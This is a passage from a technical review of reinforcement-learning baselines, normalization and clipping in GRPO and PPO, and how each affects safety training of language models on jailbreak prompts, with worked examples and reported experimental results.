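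*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two families of attack on three open models and found that success also varied substantially with the attack settings. It recommends reporting how far the best result is from the average, as well as the share of prompts that succeed under at least one setting. The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. In one of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, an attack that was weaker on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the 15th. The ranking of two models could reverse in the same way if one had a few prompts with harm rates near 1 and the other had many with low rates.

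To isolate the baseline's effect, researchers would need to train copies of one model with the same data, reward and filters but different baselines, and group the results by how often the model answered each prompt harmfully before training. They would also need several answers per prompt. When Latif and colleagues tested the same checkpoints twice, with one answer to each of 200 prompts, their GRPO model was 3 percentage points less safe than the original model in one run and 5.5 points safer in the other.

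## Whether an equal average gradient means equal training

The unbiasedness proof does not guarantee that two copies of a model trained with different baselines, but otherwise identically, will end up equally safe. It covers only the average update from one set of weights. A training run makes thousands of individual updates, and each one changes the model that generates the next batch of answers, so two methods with the same average update can still produce different harm rates on a jailbreak prompt.

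### Noise in the two-answer example

At a harm rate of 0.9, the expected push on the harmful answer's logit is −0.09 with any baseline. The push from one sampled answer is its weight times 0.1 if the answer is harmful, or times −0.9 if it is safe.

| Scores and baseline | Push if the harmful answer comes up (90%) | Push if the safe answer comes up (10%) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
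| −1 and 0, no baseline | −0.10 | 0 | −0.09 | 0.0009 |
| −1 and 0, baseline −0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.09 | 0.0576 |
| 0 and +1, no baseline | 0 | −0.90 | −0.09 | 0.0729 |
| −1 and 0, baseline −0.1 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |

The variance is the average squared push minus the square of the average push. For the fixed penalty in the first row, that is

0.9 × 0.10² + 0.1 × 0² − 0.09² = 0.0009

and with the expected reward as the baseline it is

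0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.81² − 0.09² = 0.0576

Here the per-prompt baseline gives the updates 64 times the variance they have under the fixed penalty. A baseline of −0.1 removes the variance entirely, because both answers then produce the same update.

For any harm rate h and baseline b, the variance is h(1 − h)(b + 1 − h)². It is lowest at b = −(1 − h), whereas the expected reward is −h. These are equal at a harm rate of 0.5. On an easy prompt with a harm rate of 0.1, using the expected reward as the baseline gives a variance of 0.0576, compared with 0.0729 for the fixed penalty.

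This seems to contradict the usual advice that the expected reward is the least noisy baseline. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, give the general formula:

b* = E[ r · ‖s‖² ] / E[ ‖s‖² ], where s = ∇ log π(y | x)

This is an average reward that gives more weight to answers that move the model further. It equals the expected reward if good and bad answers move the model about equally. In the two-answer example they don't, because the squared rates are 0.01 for the harmful answer and 0.81 for the safe one. The formula gives −0.009/0.09, or −0.1.

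The imbalance arises because a single harmful answer has nearly all the probability. If the model could instead give 900 harmful answers and 100 safe ones, each with a probability of 0.001, the harm rate would still be 0.9, but every answer would move the logits by the same amount, so the least noisy baseline would be −0.9. Summed over all 1,000 logits, the variance would be about 0.90 without a baseline and 0.09 with it. The fixed penalty's 64-fold advantage is therefore specific to the toy case. A jailbreak prompt that leads to many different harmful answers should behave more like the thousand-answer version.

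### Where the lost probability goes

Having several harmful answers also changes what a penalty does. Suppose a model gives harmful answers A and B with a probability of 0.45 each and a safe answer S with a probability of 0.10. If it samples A and receives a penalty of −1, the logits change in these proportions:

A: −0.55, B: +0.45, S: +0.10

When a small step penalizes harmful answer A, about 94% of the probability A loses goes to B, the other harmful answer, and only 6% goes to the safe answer, S. The penalty discourages A without favoring safety over another way of being harmful. Penalties on B return most of the probability to A, so only the small gains for S accumulate.

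In a group of four A's and four B's, a fixed penalty pushes A and B down by 0.05 each and S up by 0.10, averaged over the eight answers. A group average produces no update from this group. It makes up the difference in mixed groups, where the safe answer itself has a large positive advantage.

| Harmful answers in the group of eight | Push on S, fixed penalty | Push on S, group average |
|---|---|---|
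| 8 | +0.100 | 0 |
| 7 | +0.088 | +0.109 |
| 6 | +0.075 | +0.188 |
| Average over all groups | +0.090 | +0.079 |

The remaining gap in the last row is the usual factor of seven eighths.

A single penalty can even make the safe answer less likely. If the probabilities are instead 0.05 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.10 for S, penalizing a sampled A pushes B's logit up by 0.85 and S's by only 0.10, so B gains probability at the expense of both A and S. Penalties on B raise S's probability and are much more common, so S still gains on average. But a positive advantage on a sampled S raises its probability every time. With a baseline, most of the pressure on a jailbreak prompt therefore comes from rare updates that reliably favor S.

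### Runs that never sample a safe answer

Those rare updates may never happen. Suppose the safe answer has a probability of 0.0001, and the model answers the prompt 8,000 times during training, in 1,000 groups of eight. If nothing else changes the model, the chance that all 8,000 answers are harmful is 0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 45%. In those runs, a group-average baseline produces no reward-driven update from this prompt.

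With a fixed penalty, each visit raises the safe answer's logit by 0.0001 times the learning rate. With one harmful answer and a learning rate of 1, the safe answer's probability is guaranteed to rise over the whole run, but only from 0.01% to about 0.0125%, which is too small an increase to matter.

A larger learning rate can make the difference between the methods matter, because each gain in the safe answer's probability makes the next update larger. With a learning rate of 20, the safe answer in the two-answer case becomes more likely than the harmful one after about 250 visits. With a group average, only 18% of runs would have sampled even one safe answer by then. The two methods therefore reach very different harm rates, although they start with nearly the same expected update.

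This advantage disappears if the harmful probability is split evenly between A and B. Suppose the first group contains five A's and three B's. At the same learning rate, the fixed penalty lowers A's logit by 2.5 and raises B's by 2.5. B then takes most of the probability, and the safe answer's probability falls to about a sixth of its starting value. A group average would leave all three probabilities unchanged. About 73% of all-harmful groups have an uneven split between A and B.

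This may help explain why Xiong and colleagues found that REINFORCE improved most on mathematics when they dropped problems where every sampled answer was wrong. A fixed penalty uses groups that a group average ignores, but much of the training it adds only shifts probability at random among bad answers. These examples also leave out the effect of training on other prompts.

### Baselines and early commitment

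Even two baselines with equal variance can lead to different results. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) took the least noisy baseline and raised or lowered it by the same amount, which adds equal noise either way. They compared the two resulting baselines on bandits, simple problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of a few actions and receives a reward.

Their bandit had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The learner initially picked the best action 0.6% of the time and the worst 88% of the time. With the baseline lowered by 0.5, the learner quickly settled on one action, which in some of the 15 runs was the one worth 0.7. With the baseline raised by 0.5, every run ended at the best action.

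Chung and colleagues call this early settling "committal behavior." A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat what it just did, even if that was a poor choice. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, which pushes the learner to try something else. This can slow learning, but the learner is less likely to get stuck.

These experiments used natural policy gradient, which accounts for how strongly each weight change alters the policy. For a softmax over actions, it divides the update to the sampled action's logit by that action's probability, so rare actions cause very large updates. PPO and GRPO do not make this division. The paper's main theorem is also about natural policy gradient on a three-action bandit. In that setting, the least noisy baseline can leave the learner permanently on a worse action, while a noisier one guarantees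 success.

Chung and colleagues prove that ordinary policy gradient with two actions eventually finds the better one, but in practice, with a negative baseline, the learner could still stay near the worse action for a long time. They saw a similar pattern with natural policy gradient in a small maze of four rooms. With the lowest baseline, the learner got stuck on a policy that reached none of the goals. With higher baselines, it earned more reward but did not fully reach the best policy.

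When harmful answers score −1 and safe ones 0, an accurate per-prompt baseline is not committal toward harm, because the expected reward lies between the two scores. Harmful answers therefore get negative advantages and safe ones get positive advantages. A fixed penalty isn't committal either, since it pushes down every harmful answer and gives safe ones no weight. The risk is greater with rewards that mix harm and helpfulness. In the earlier example of four harmful answers, the complete instructions scored above the group average, so sampling them made them more likely.

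*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) gives the strongest theoretical case for using the expected reward as the baseline. It studies natural policy gradient with rewards between 0 and 1. An earlier theorem showed that without a baseline and with strictly positive rewards, the learner may never find the best action. If the learner happens to pick a poor action many times in a row, that action's logit rises by a similar amount each time and the total probability of all the others shrinks exponentially, so the learner can keep picking the same action forever.

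Subtracting the true expected reward prevents this. As one action comes to dominate, the expected reward approaches that action's own reward, so its advantage approaches zero. The total probability of the other actions then falls no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, so the learner will eventually try one of them. The paper proves that the learner reaches the best policy with probability one under suitable learning rates. Variance is unbounded with or without the baseline, so controlling variance is not how the baseline achieves this.

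The failure without a baseline depends on positive rewards, which raise a harmful answer's logit each time it is repeated. A fixed penalty lowers the logit, so the failure does not arise. Ordinary policy gradient also avoids the failure. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, without a baseline, it finds the best action in a bandit with any constant learning rate. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) had already shown that such a guarantee does not require variance reduction.

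The 2025 proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, which fails when every harmful answer scores −1. The paper conjectures that the result holds without this assumption but does not prove it. The guarantee also does not cover how long learning takes. In a simulation by Mei and colleagues that did use the expected reward as a baseline, a learner started with 88% of its probability on the second-best of 20 actions. It needed about 8 million updates to move away from that action, which is more times than any safety run visits a jailbreak prompt.

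### How PPO's clipping limits rare safe answers

The proof leaves out the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far one batch of answers can move the model. With the usual limit of 0.2, an answer stops pushing up the probability of a token with a positive advantage once that probability has risen by 20%.

The limit lets a rare token's probability rise only very slightly. *DAPO* (2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.01, which reaches the limit at 0.012. A token at 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never applies. In the paper's training runs, the tokens stopped by the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

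Suppose the token with probability 0.01 is the first word of a refusal, and that starting with it usually leads to a safe answer. If each batch containing the token raised its probability exactly to the limit, the probability would pass 0.5 after 22 such batches. With groups of eight, that would take about 85 visits to the prompt on average, because most early groups would not contain the token. A run that visited the prompt only three times could raise the probability to at most about 0.017 through these updates.

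This limit affects a fixed penalty less, because the penalty works by lowering the probability of harmful tokens. If a harmful opening word has a probability of 0.99, the lower limit allows it to fall to 0.792 in one batch, so the refusal word can rise as high as 0.208. With a per-prompt baseline, the reward for the refusal word stops raising its probability at 0.012, and only the small penalty on harmful answers can raise it further.

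The fixed penalty may not use the extra room, because the push on a harmful token with probability 0.99 is weak, as the two-answer example showed, and a small learning rate may not bring either token near its limit. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that if the old and new probabilities are the same, the ratio is one and the gradient is unchanged. The limit matters in runs such as DAPO's, which made 16 updates per batch. It has no effect in a run that makes only one update per batch, if the sampling and training software agree on the probabilities.

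Developers can loosen the upper limit separately. DAPO raised it from 0.2 to 0.28 and kept the lower limit at 0.2, which increased accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 36% to 38%. *BAPO* (2025) also found that loosening the upper limit helped, but that loosening the lower limit hurt performance and made the model's outputs less varied.

*UP* (2026) calculates that a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.0128 under the upper clipping limit of 0.28. *BandPO* (2026) estimates that an unlikely action would need an upper limit of about 5 to gain about 0.4 in probability. These papers are about helping models explore new ways to solve problems. Clipping should hold back a rare refusal in the same way, but the papers don't measure its effect on jailbreak prompts.

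### Harmful answers from another source

Red-teamers often supply harmful answers that the current model would rarely write. The proof does not apply to these answers because it covers only those the model samples itself. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that a baseline plays a different role when the answers come from another source.

Subtracting a baseline of −0.9 adds 0.9 to the weight of every answer. If the answers all come from a source that seeks out harm, that added weight trains the model to imitate them. For example, if two such answers score −0.8 and −1.0, the baseline is their average, −0.9. The answer scoring −0.8 then gets a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely, even if the model would almost never have written it.

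*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reports this problem in practice. When the baseline was the average reward of deliberately sampled bad outputs, the model quickly learned to produce outputs with low rewards, though not the lowest. A higher baseline helped, and the paper suggests using the expected reward of the model's own answers. If that expected reward were −0.1 in the example above, both harmful answers would get negative advantages.

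Penalizing a fixed collection of bad answers without a baseline causes a different problem. The model keeps receiving penalties for those answers even after it stops giving them, which doesn't happen when it samples its own answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that these naive penalties can push logits toward minus infinity and eventually break the model.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that simply training a model away from harmful answers significantly damaged its performance. They instead combine direct training on refusals with a penalty that weakens once a harmful answer becomes much less likely than it was under a reference model.

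### Training on penalties alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested fixed penalties more directly in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, by removing the rewards for good answers and seeing whether a model still improved at mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, with eight sampled answers each. One version learned only from wrong answers, which scored −1, and another only from correct answers, which scored +1. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in the stated number of attempts.

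| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 |
| Both, correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 |

Training only with penalties for wrong answers came close to GRPO and PPO in first-attempt accuracy. It also preserved the model's ability to find a solution over many attempts, which training only on correct answers reduced. On MATH, Qwen3-4B without its thinking mode reached 94.0% with penalties alone and 93.9% with GRPO.

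Zhu and colleagues attribute their result to the same redistribution as in the three-answer example, where penalizing a token raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. This works well in their experiments because the model already assigns relatively high probability to good alternatives. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of the MATH test problems on the first attempt and nearly all of them within 256 attempts.

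On a jailbreak prompt with a harm rate of 0.99, most of the likely alternatives to a harmful response may be harmful too. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports this concern. It found that training on wrong answers alone worked in areas where the model was already strong but brought no noticeable improvement where it was weak. Training on correct answers alone did better there. A safety-trained model may be good at refusing in general but still weak on a particular jailbreak.

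The gains in variety are also less useful for safety, because a single harmful answer in 256 attempts can be a failure, while solving a mathematics problem once in 256 attempts counts as a success. A safety test would have to measure how often all the answers were safe, which the mathematics results do not show.

Decugis and colleagues examined the balance between rewards and penalties on coding, mathematics and software engineering tasks. They kept the group average but multiplied the negative advantages by a constant. The model's token choices became more varied when penalties had more weight and narrower when they had less. The best constants were 2 to 3.3 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.25 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Too much weight on penalties could block learning, especially in small models.

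They trace part of this to Adam, the optimizer most trainers use. In a group whose advantages sum to zero, the side effects on tokens the model did not sample cancel out. If the sum is negative, as with fixed penalties, those tokens all get a small upward push. Under plain gradient descent the push is negligible for very unlikely tokens, but Adam rescales it so that they all move by about the same amount. A fixed penalty on an all-harmful group could therefore raise the probability of a refusal's first word by more than the three-answer example suggests, along with the probabilities of thousands of irrelevant words.

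These experiments do not isolate the effect of the baseline, because increasing the weight on penalties also changes the expected gradient. The change is smallest on prompts with high harm rates, which matter most here. Doubling every negative advantage raises the expected safety pressure by 90% at a harm rate of 0.1, where penalties supply most of that pressure, but by only 1% at a harm rate of 0.99.

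## What dividing by the group's spread does to safety penalties

Subtracting the group average scales the expected update equally on every prompt, but standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which differs from prompt to prompt. Bay and Yearick show that, of these two steps, only the division changes what training maximizes. The division helps safety by giving more weight to prompts that the model nearly always answers harmfully, but it also means that the size of the penalty for harm no longer matters.

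### More weight for lopsided prompts

In the two-answer example, the expected push on the harmful answer's logit is −h(1 − h) at a harm rate of h. With scores of −1 and 0, the standard deviation of the rewards in a very large group is √(h(1 − h)). Dividing one by the other gives

−h(1 − h) / √(h(1 − h)) = −√(h(1 − h))

Dividing by the group's spread makes the pressure from the safety penalty shrink more slowly as the harm rate approaches 1. At a harm rate of 0.99, the pressure is 4% of its value at 0.5 without division, and 20% with division.

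*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) identifies the quantity that this update increases. Without division, training raises the average safe rate s, which is 1 − h. With division and very large groups, it raises the average of 2 · arcsin(√s). The slope of that function, 1/√(s(1 − s)), is the factor that the division adds. The slope is steep when s is near 0 or 1, so raising one prompt's safe rate from 1% to 2% increases the average about as much as raising another's from 50% to 54%.

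Most of this extra weight disappears in the small groups that trainers use. If K of eight answers are harmful, the push after division is −√(K(8 − K))/8. The last column of the table gives the average push over all possible groups, including all-harmful ones, where the push is zero. Each column shows the pressure relative to a prompt with a harm rate of 0.5.

| Harm rate | No division | Division, very large groups | Division, groups of eight |
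|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.040 | 0.20 | 0.056 |
| 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.063 | 0.006 |

At a harm rate of 0.99, nearly every mixed group of eight has exactly one safe answer. The standard deviation of such a group is 0.33, however close to 1 the true harm rate is, so dividing by it triples the group's advantages. At a harm rate of 0.5, dividing by the standard deviation doubles advantages. The relative gain for jailbreak prompts therefore cannot exceed about 43% in groups of eight. The limit is 7% in groups of four and about 100% in groups of 16.

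Bay and Yearick found a similar gap on mathematics problems. They counted a problem as extreme if the model solved it less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. With very large groups, dividing by the group's spread would raise the extreme problems' share of the total update from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation with groups of eight, the share was 14.3% without division and 17.0% with it.

Dividing by the group's spread shifts weight from prompts with middling harm rates to those at both extremes, so a prompt with a harm rate of 0.01 gains as much as one with a harm rate of 0.99. The division therefore cannot favor successful jailbreaks over failed ones. In a safety dataset where the model already refuses most prompts, much of the gain would go to those prompts.

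Dividing by the group's spread, σ, also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, which holds the model near its starting point. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in large groups, dividing by σ has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty by σ. When nearly all responses to a prompt get the same reward, σ is small, so the model can move further from its starting point. This partly addresses the concern that the KL penalty outweighs a weak safety signal on jailbreak prompts, but not when every response in the group is harmful.

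### Whether the reweighting helps

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine scale to the plain success rate. Every increasing function of the success rate is highest when all the answers are correct, so a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same best policy with any of them. The choice does affect the path training takes to that policy, so it could matter for a safety run that visits each jailbreak prompt only a few times and stops well short of the best policy.

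Other methods correspond to other scales. Davis and Recht show that fine-tuning a model only on its own good answers, averaging their gradients within each group and skipping groups that have none, approximately maximizes the average logarithm of the success rate. For groups of eight in the two-answer example, the pressure becomes h(1 − h⁸). At a harm rate of 0.99, the pressure is 15% of its value at 0.5. That is nearly three times the relative weight that standard GRPO gives, even though this method never penalizes a harmful answer.

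Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) make a more positive case for division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They study a simplified model in which each problem has one correct answer, and prove that the curvature of the objective on a problem is at most proportional to the variance of its reward. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. When the variance is low, the curvature is low too, so a trainer can take a larger step without overshooting. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the step larger in these cases.

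Their experiments support this under some conditions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics with eight answers per problem. After 300 iterations, standard GRPO led the version without division by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. It also did better than a version that divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which scales every prompt by the same factor. Larger steps overall therefore don't explain the whole gain. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the three versions finished with about the same results.

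In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the average solve rate on the initially hardest quarter of problems reached 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it. Faster learning in general could explain some of the difference, because when scores are one point apart, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, and dividing by it at least doubles every update.

The reweighting can also do harm when the rewards are noisy. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the probability that altering a gene would strongly affect a cell. The average gap between the model's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 with GRPO that didn't divide by the group's spread. The gap was also 0.04 with PPO and with leave-one-out averages.

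They trace the problem to scoring every answer in a group against the same experimental result. When the model leans toward "yes" and the result is "no", the scores are widely spread, so dividing by their standard deviation shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. When the result is "yes", the scores are closer together, so dividing enlarges the reward for overconfidence. A safety training run could have a similar problem if it picked one of several judges at random for each group, because dividing would reduce the influence of whichever judge gave the most widely spread scores.

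### When all the harmful answers have slightly different scores

These derivations assume only two possible scores. With a graded safety score, division can turn trivial differences into large advantages. Suppose four harmful answers to a jailbreak prompt have safety scores of 0.010, 0.009, 0.008 and 0.007. After subtraction alone, the first has an advantage of +0.0015, which is too small to matter. After division it has +1.34, the same as if the four scores had been 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

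A group of all-harmful answers then produces a full-sized update based on differences that may be only noise in the scorer. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, reports a related problem in a setting where advantages varied within each answer. Dividing by a very small standard deviation inflated those advantages and could worsen performance.

The division matters even more when the reward mixes harm with helpfulness. In the earlier example, where the reward was helpfulness minus twice the harm, complete working instructions had an advantage of +0.4 in a group of four harmful answers. Dividing by the group's standard deviation of 0.29 raises this to +1.37. If a refusal scoring 0 replaces the garbled attempt, it has an advantage of +1.03, but the group's standard deviation is now 0.62, so division raises the advantage only to +1.66. The refusal's advantage is more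 than two and a half times that of the complete instructions in the all-harmful group before division, but only about 1.2 times after it.

### Why a larger penalty changes nothing

A developer who finds that a model still answers jailbreak prompts might raise the penalty for harm from 1 to 10. If harm is the only thing the reward measures, this multiplies each reward, the group average and the standard deviation by ten, so standard GRPO produces the same advantages:

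(10r − 10μ) / 10σ = (r − μ) / σ

How much this matters depends on what else is in the batch. In a run that trains only on safety, the Adam optimizer would remove most of a uniform change of scale anyway. But if the batch also contains math problems, a larger penalty would normally shift the model's updates toward safety. Standard GRPO prevents that shift by dividing by the group's spread, so the developer has to add more safety prompts or multiply the safety prompts' advantages after the division.

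With the mixed reward, a larger penalty has some effect, but dividing by the group's spread limits it. The table compares the refusal in the mixed group with the complete instructions in the all-harmful group.

| Penalty for harm | Refusal, no division | Refusal, with division | Complete instructions, no division | Complete instructions, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.03 | +1.66 | +0.40 | +1.37 |
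| 20 | +14.53 | +1.73 | +0.40 | +1.37 |

Without division by the group's spread, the higher penalty can give a rare refusal enough advantage to outweigh many all-harmful groups that reinforce the complete instructions. Division caps every advantage in a group of four at √3, or about 1.73, so the higher penalty barely increases the refusal's advantage.

The size of the penalty also does not affect the policy that training would eventually reach. Vojnovic and Yun analyze the policies that GRPO without clipping would leave unchanged. For a prompt with two possible answers and very large groups, they prove that the better answer ends up with probability at least 1/(1 + β²), where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. At β = 0.04, which was the default in a widely used training library, the harm rate would end at or below 0.16% for any positive penalty on harm. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) gives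 a different formula for the long-run policy, but that formula also depends only on the standardized reward.

Without the division, Vojnovic and Yun's condition gives a harm rate of at most β divided by the penalty, which is 4% for a penalty of 1 and 0.4% for a penalty of 10. In this idealized setting, division is therefore safer unless the penalty is above about 25, but it removes the developer's control over the result. These limits assume that training continues until the policy stops changing, which is unlikely on a jailbreak prompt where learning starts very slowly.

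### Standardizing each objective separately

The cancellation is a particular problem for methods like Safe RLHF that raise a multiplier on harm until a model meets a safety limit. If GRPO divides the multiplier out again, the limit has no force. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyze the general case, in which training combines a reward R and a cost C into one score:

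S = λ_R · R − λ_C · C

Standard GRPO then divides by σ_S, the standard deviation of the combined score. They show that this gives the standardized cost a weight of λ_C · σ_C / σ_S instead of λ_C. Because σ_S also depends on λ_C, changing λ_C changes the weight on the reward too. If costs dominate the score, raising λ_C further mostly reduces the weight on the reward and hardly increases the weight on cost.

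Their repair standardizes the reward and the cost separately and applies the multipliers afterwards:

A = λ_R · (R − μ_R) / σ_R − λ_C · (C − μ_C) / σ_C

Each multiplier now sets the weight of its own term, but this does not restore the original objective, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. Within one group, dividing the combined score by σ_S changes only the overall size of the update, so the balance between reward and cost stays as the multipliers set it. Standardizing reward and cost separately changes that balance, because it gives a cost that barely varies the same spread as a reward that varies a lot.

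On a jailbreak prompt, this gives a lone safe answer in a group of eight a cost term of +2.65 times the multiplier, and the multiplier can grow. But if every answer in the group is harmful and the costs are equal, the cost term is zero and the helpfulness term keeps its full size, so the update still favors the complete instructions unless the method lowers the weight on reward as it raises the weight on cost. Girgis and colleagues' version does this because its multipliers always sum to one.

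They tested both versions on driving and mathematics. In the driving test, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model had to plan routes while avoiding collisions and staying on the road. On real scenes, it scored 0.774 overall with separate standardization and 0.743 with the combined score. On synthetic scenes, it scored 0.516 and 0.436, respectively. In the mathematics test, the reward favored short answers and the constraints required correct ones. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of problems correctly with separate standardization and 73.1% with the combined score. PPO with a learned critic and the same kind of constraints reached 89.1%.

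The combined score did not always weaken the constraints. In a simple grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava, the combined score reduced violations to nearly zero, well below the 1% the researchers had allowed, even though the multipliers were small. The distortion can therefore make training stricter or laxer than the developer intended. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same separate standardization to train robot policies, and GDPO, developed around the same time, also standardizes each reward separately.

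### A safety budget with and without division

Han provides the most direct test of these effects on harmful requests. The runs on the 2-billion-parameter vision-language model used eight prompts per step and sampled four answers to each. On harmful prompts, the basic reward was 1 − p, where p is a scoring model's estimate of the probability that the answer gives real help with the request. On benign prompts, the reward favored useful answers and discouraged refusals.

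Han then set two budgets. The average harm probability on harmful prompts and the average refusal probability on benign prompts were each supposed to stay at or below 0.10. Each budget had a multiplier λ that, as in Safe RLHF, rose while the estimated rate was over the limit:

λ_new = λ + 0.5 · (estimated rate − 0.10)

The estimated rate is a running average of the scorer's probabilities, and λ stays between 0 and 10. The total reward on a harmful prompt is 1 − p − λp, or 1 − (1 + λ)p. The factor 1 + λ multiplies every difference between answers in a group, so it cancels when standard GRPO divides by the group's spread.

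The scorer, a frozen 4-billion-parameter language model, caused a separate problem. It ranked answers well but overestimated refusals on benign prompts, giving an average probability of 0.18 when the true rate was 0.02. The model being trained therefore appeared to be over its refusal budget throughout training, so the multiplier on refusals kept rising and pushed against refusing in general. Han calibrated the scorer by fitting an increasing function from its probabilities to a stronger judge's labels, using about 200 labeled answers for each question the scorer had to answer. This reduced the error in the average to about 0.01.

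The calibrated probabilities were used only in the penalty and the estimated rate. The basic reward kept the original probabilities because the fitted calibration function has flat steps, which would have given some different answers the same score. With calibration, the factor 1 + λ no longer cancels exactly, but dividing by the group's spread still fixes the overall size of the advantages.

A separate language model judged the trained models' answers to 1,037 adversarial prompts that Han had kept out of training. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over three random seeds. The original model's rate was 17.1%.

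| Advantage | No budget | Budget, original scorer | Budget, calibrated scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 8.9% | – | 10.2% |
| Subtraction only | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Each objective standardized separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

(Without a budget there is only one objective, so the first and third methods are identical.)

With standard GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, the harm multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet the model ended no safer than without a harm budget in any of the three runs. Without division, the calibrated budget cut harm by more than half. In single runs without division that used a different scorer, tightening the budget from 0.20 to 0.10 to 0.05 lowered harm from 12.0% to 7.6% to 6.5%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch did not solve the problem, since harm was 8.3% without a budget and 7.5% with a calibrated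 one. A larger multiplier mostly increased the batch's spread, which shrank the advantages on benign prompts.

The first column is weaker evidence for the extra weight on lopsided prompts. Harm was 4.2 points lower with division, but in groups of four with two possible scores, division raises the relative weight of such prompts by at most 7%. Larger updates are a more likely explanation, because division enlarges the advantages and all the runs used the same learning rate and KL coefficient. The standard GRPO runs ended at a KL distance of 0.04 to 0.07 from the starting model. Without division, even the runs with a calibrated budget moved only 0.02 to 0.04. A higher learning rate for the runs without division might have closed much of the gap.

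How far the model moved does not explain why the budget failed under standard GRPO. In the one seed for which Han reports both figures, the model trained with standard GRPO and a calibrated budget moved further than the one trained without division (0.037 against 0.024) but gave more harmful answers (10.6% against 7.1%). The budget also kept its effect at three times the learning rate. Separate standardization moved the model about twice as far as subtraction alone, so its lower rate of harmful answers (4.8% against 6.1%) may partly reflect larger steps.

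With a calibrated budget, the safest models refused 1% to 2% of 400 benign requests, so their safety did not come from refusing everything. The gains also carried over to HADES, a set of attacks that hide harmful intent in images and that Han did not use in training. Harm on HADES was 28.9% with standard GRPO and no budget, and 12.8% with separate standardization and a calibrated budget. Telling the original model to decline harmful requests lowered harm on the main test to 5.0% without any training, but the model then refused 25% of the 100 benign requests in the held-out set.

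It is unclear how far these results extend to larger models. An 8-billion-parameter model already met the harm budget, so the calibrated multiplier stayed at zero and its effect could not be tested. Han's filtered training set also contained few prompts with harm rates near 1. Answers to such prompts rarely differ in harmfulness, so a larger multiplier would rarely have an effect.

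## Whether learned critics behave differently from group averages

Unlike a group average, a learned critic can use what it learned from other prompts and earlier batches, and its prediction can change partway through an answer. In principle, this lets training concentrate the update on the words that made an answer harmful, and penalize harmful answers even when every answer in the group is harmful. How well this works in practice depends on the critic's accuracy.

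### How a critic's predictions become advantages

A critic usually starts as a copy of the language model or the reward model, with an output layer that gives one number at each token. It trains on the answers that the language model samples, by reducing the squared error

(V(sₜ) − R)²

averaged over all tokens. V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction from the prompt and the text so far, and R is the reward that the finished answer received. Every token in an answer has the same target, R, but the targets differ between answers. On a prompt with a harm rate of 0.9, nine answers in ten have a target of −1, so the best prediction before the answer starts is −0.9. If nearly every answer that opens with a refusal ends up safe, the best prediction after such an opening is close to 0.

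*Le Critique* (2026) points out that a critic's correct prediction at the prompt equals the expected leave-one-out average. An accurate critic and a group average therefore start from the same baseline in expectation and differ only once the model begins to write.

PPO usually computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) presented in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, a paper on simulated robots. The method first measures how much each token changes the prediction:

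δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

At the last token, the actual reward takes the place of V(sₜ₊₁). The advantage of a token is its own change plus all the later ones, with weights that shrink at each step:

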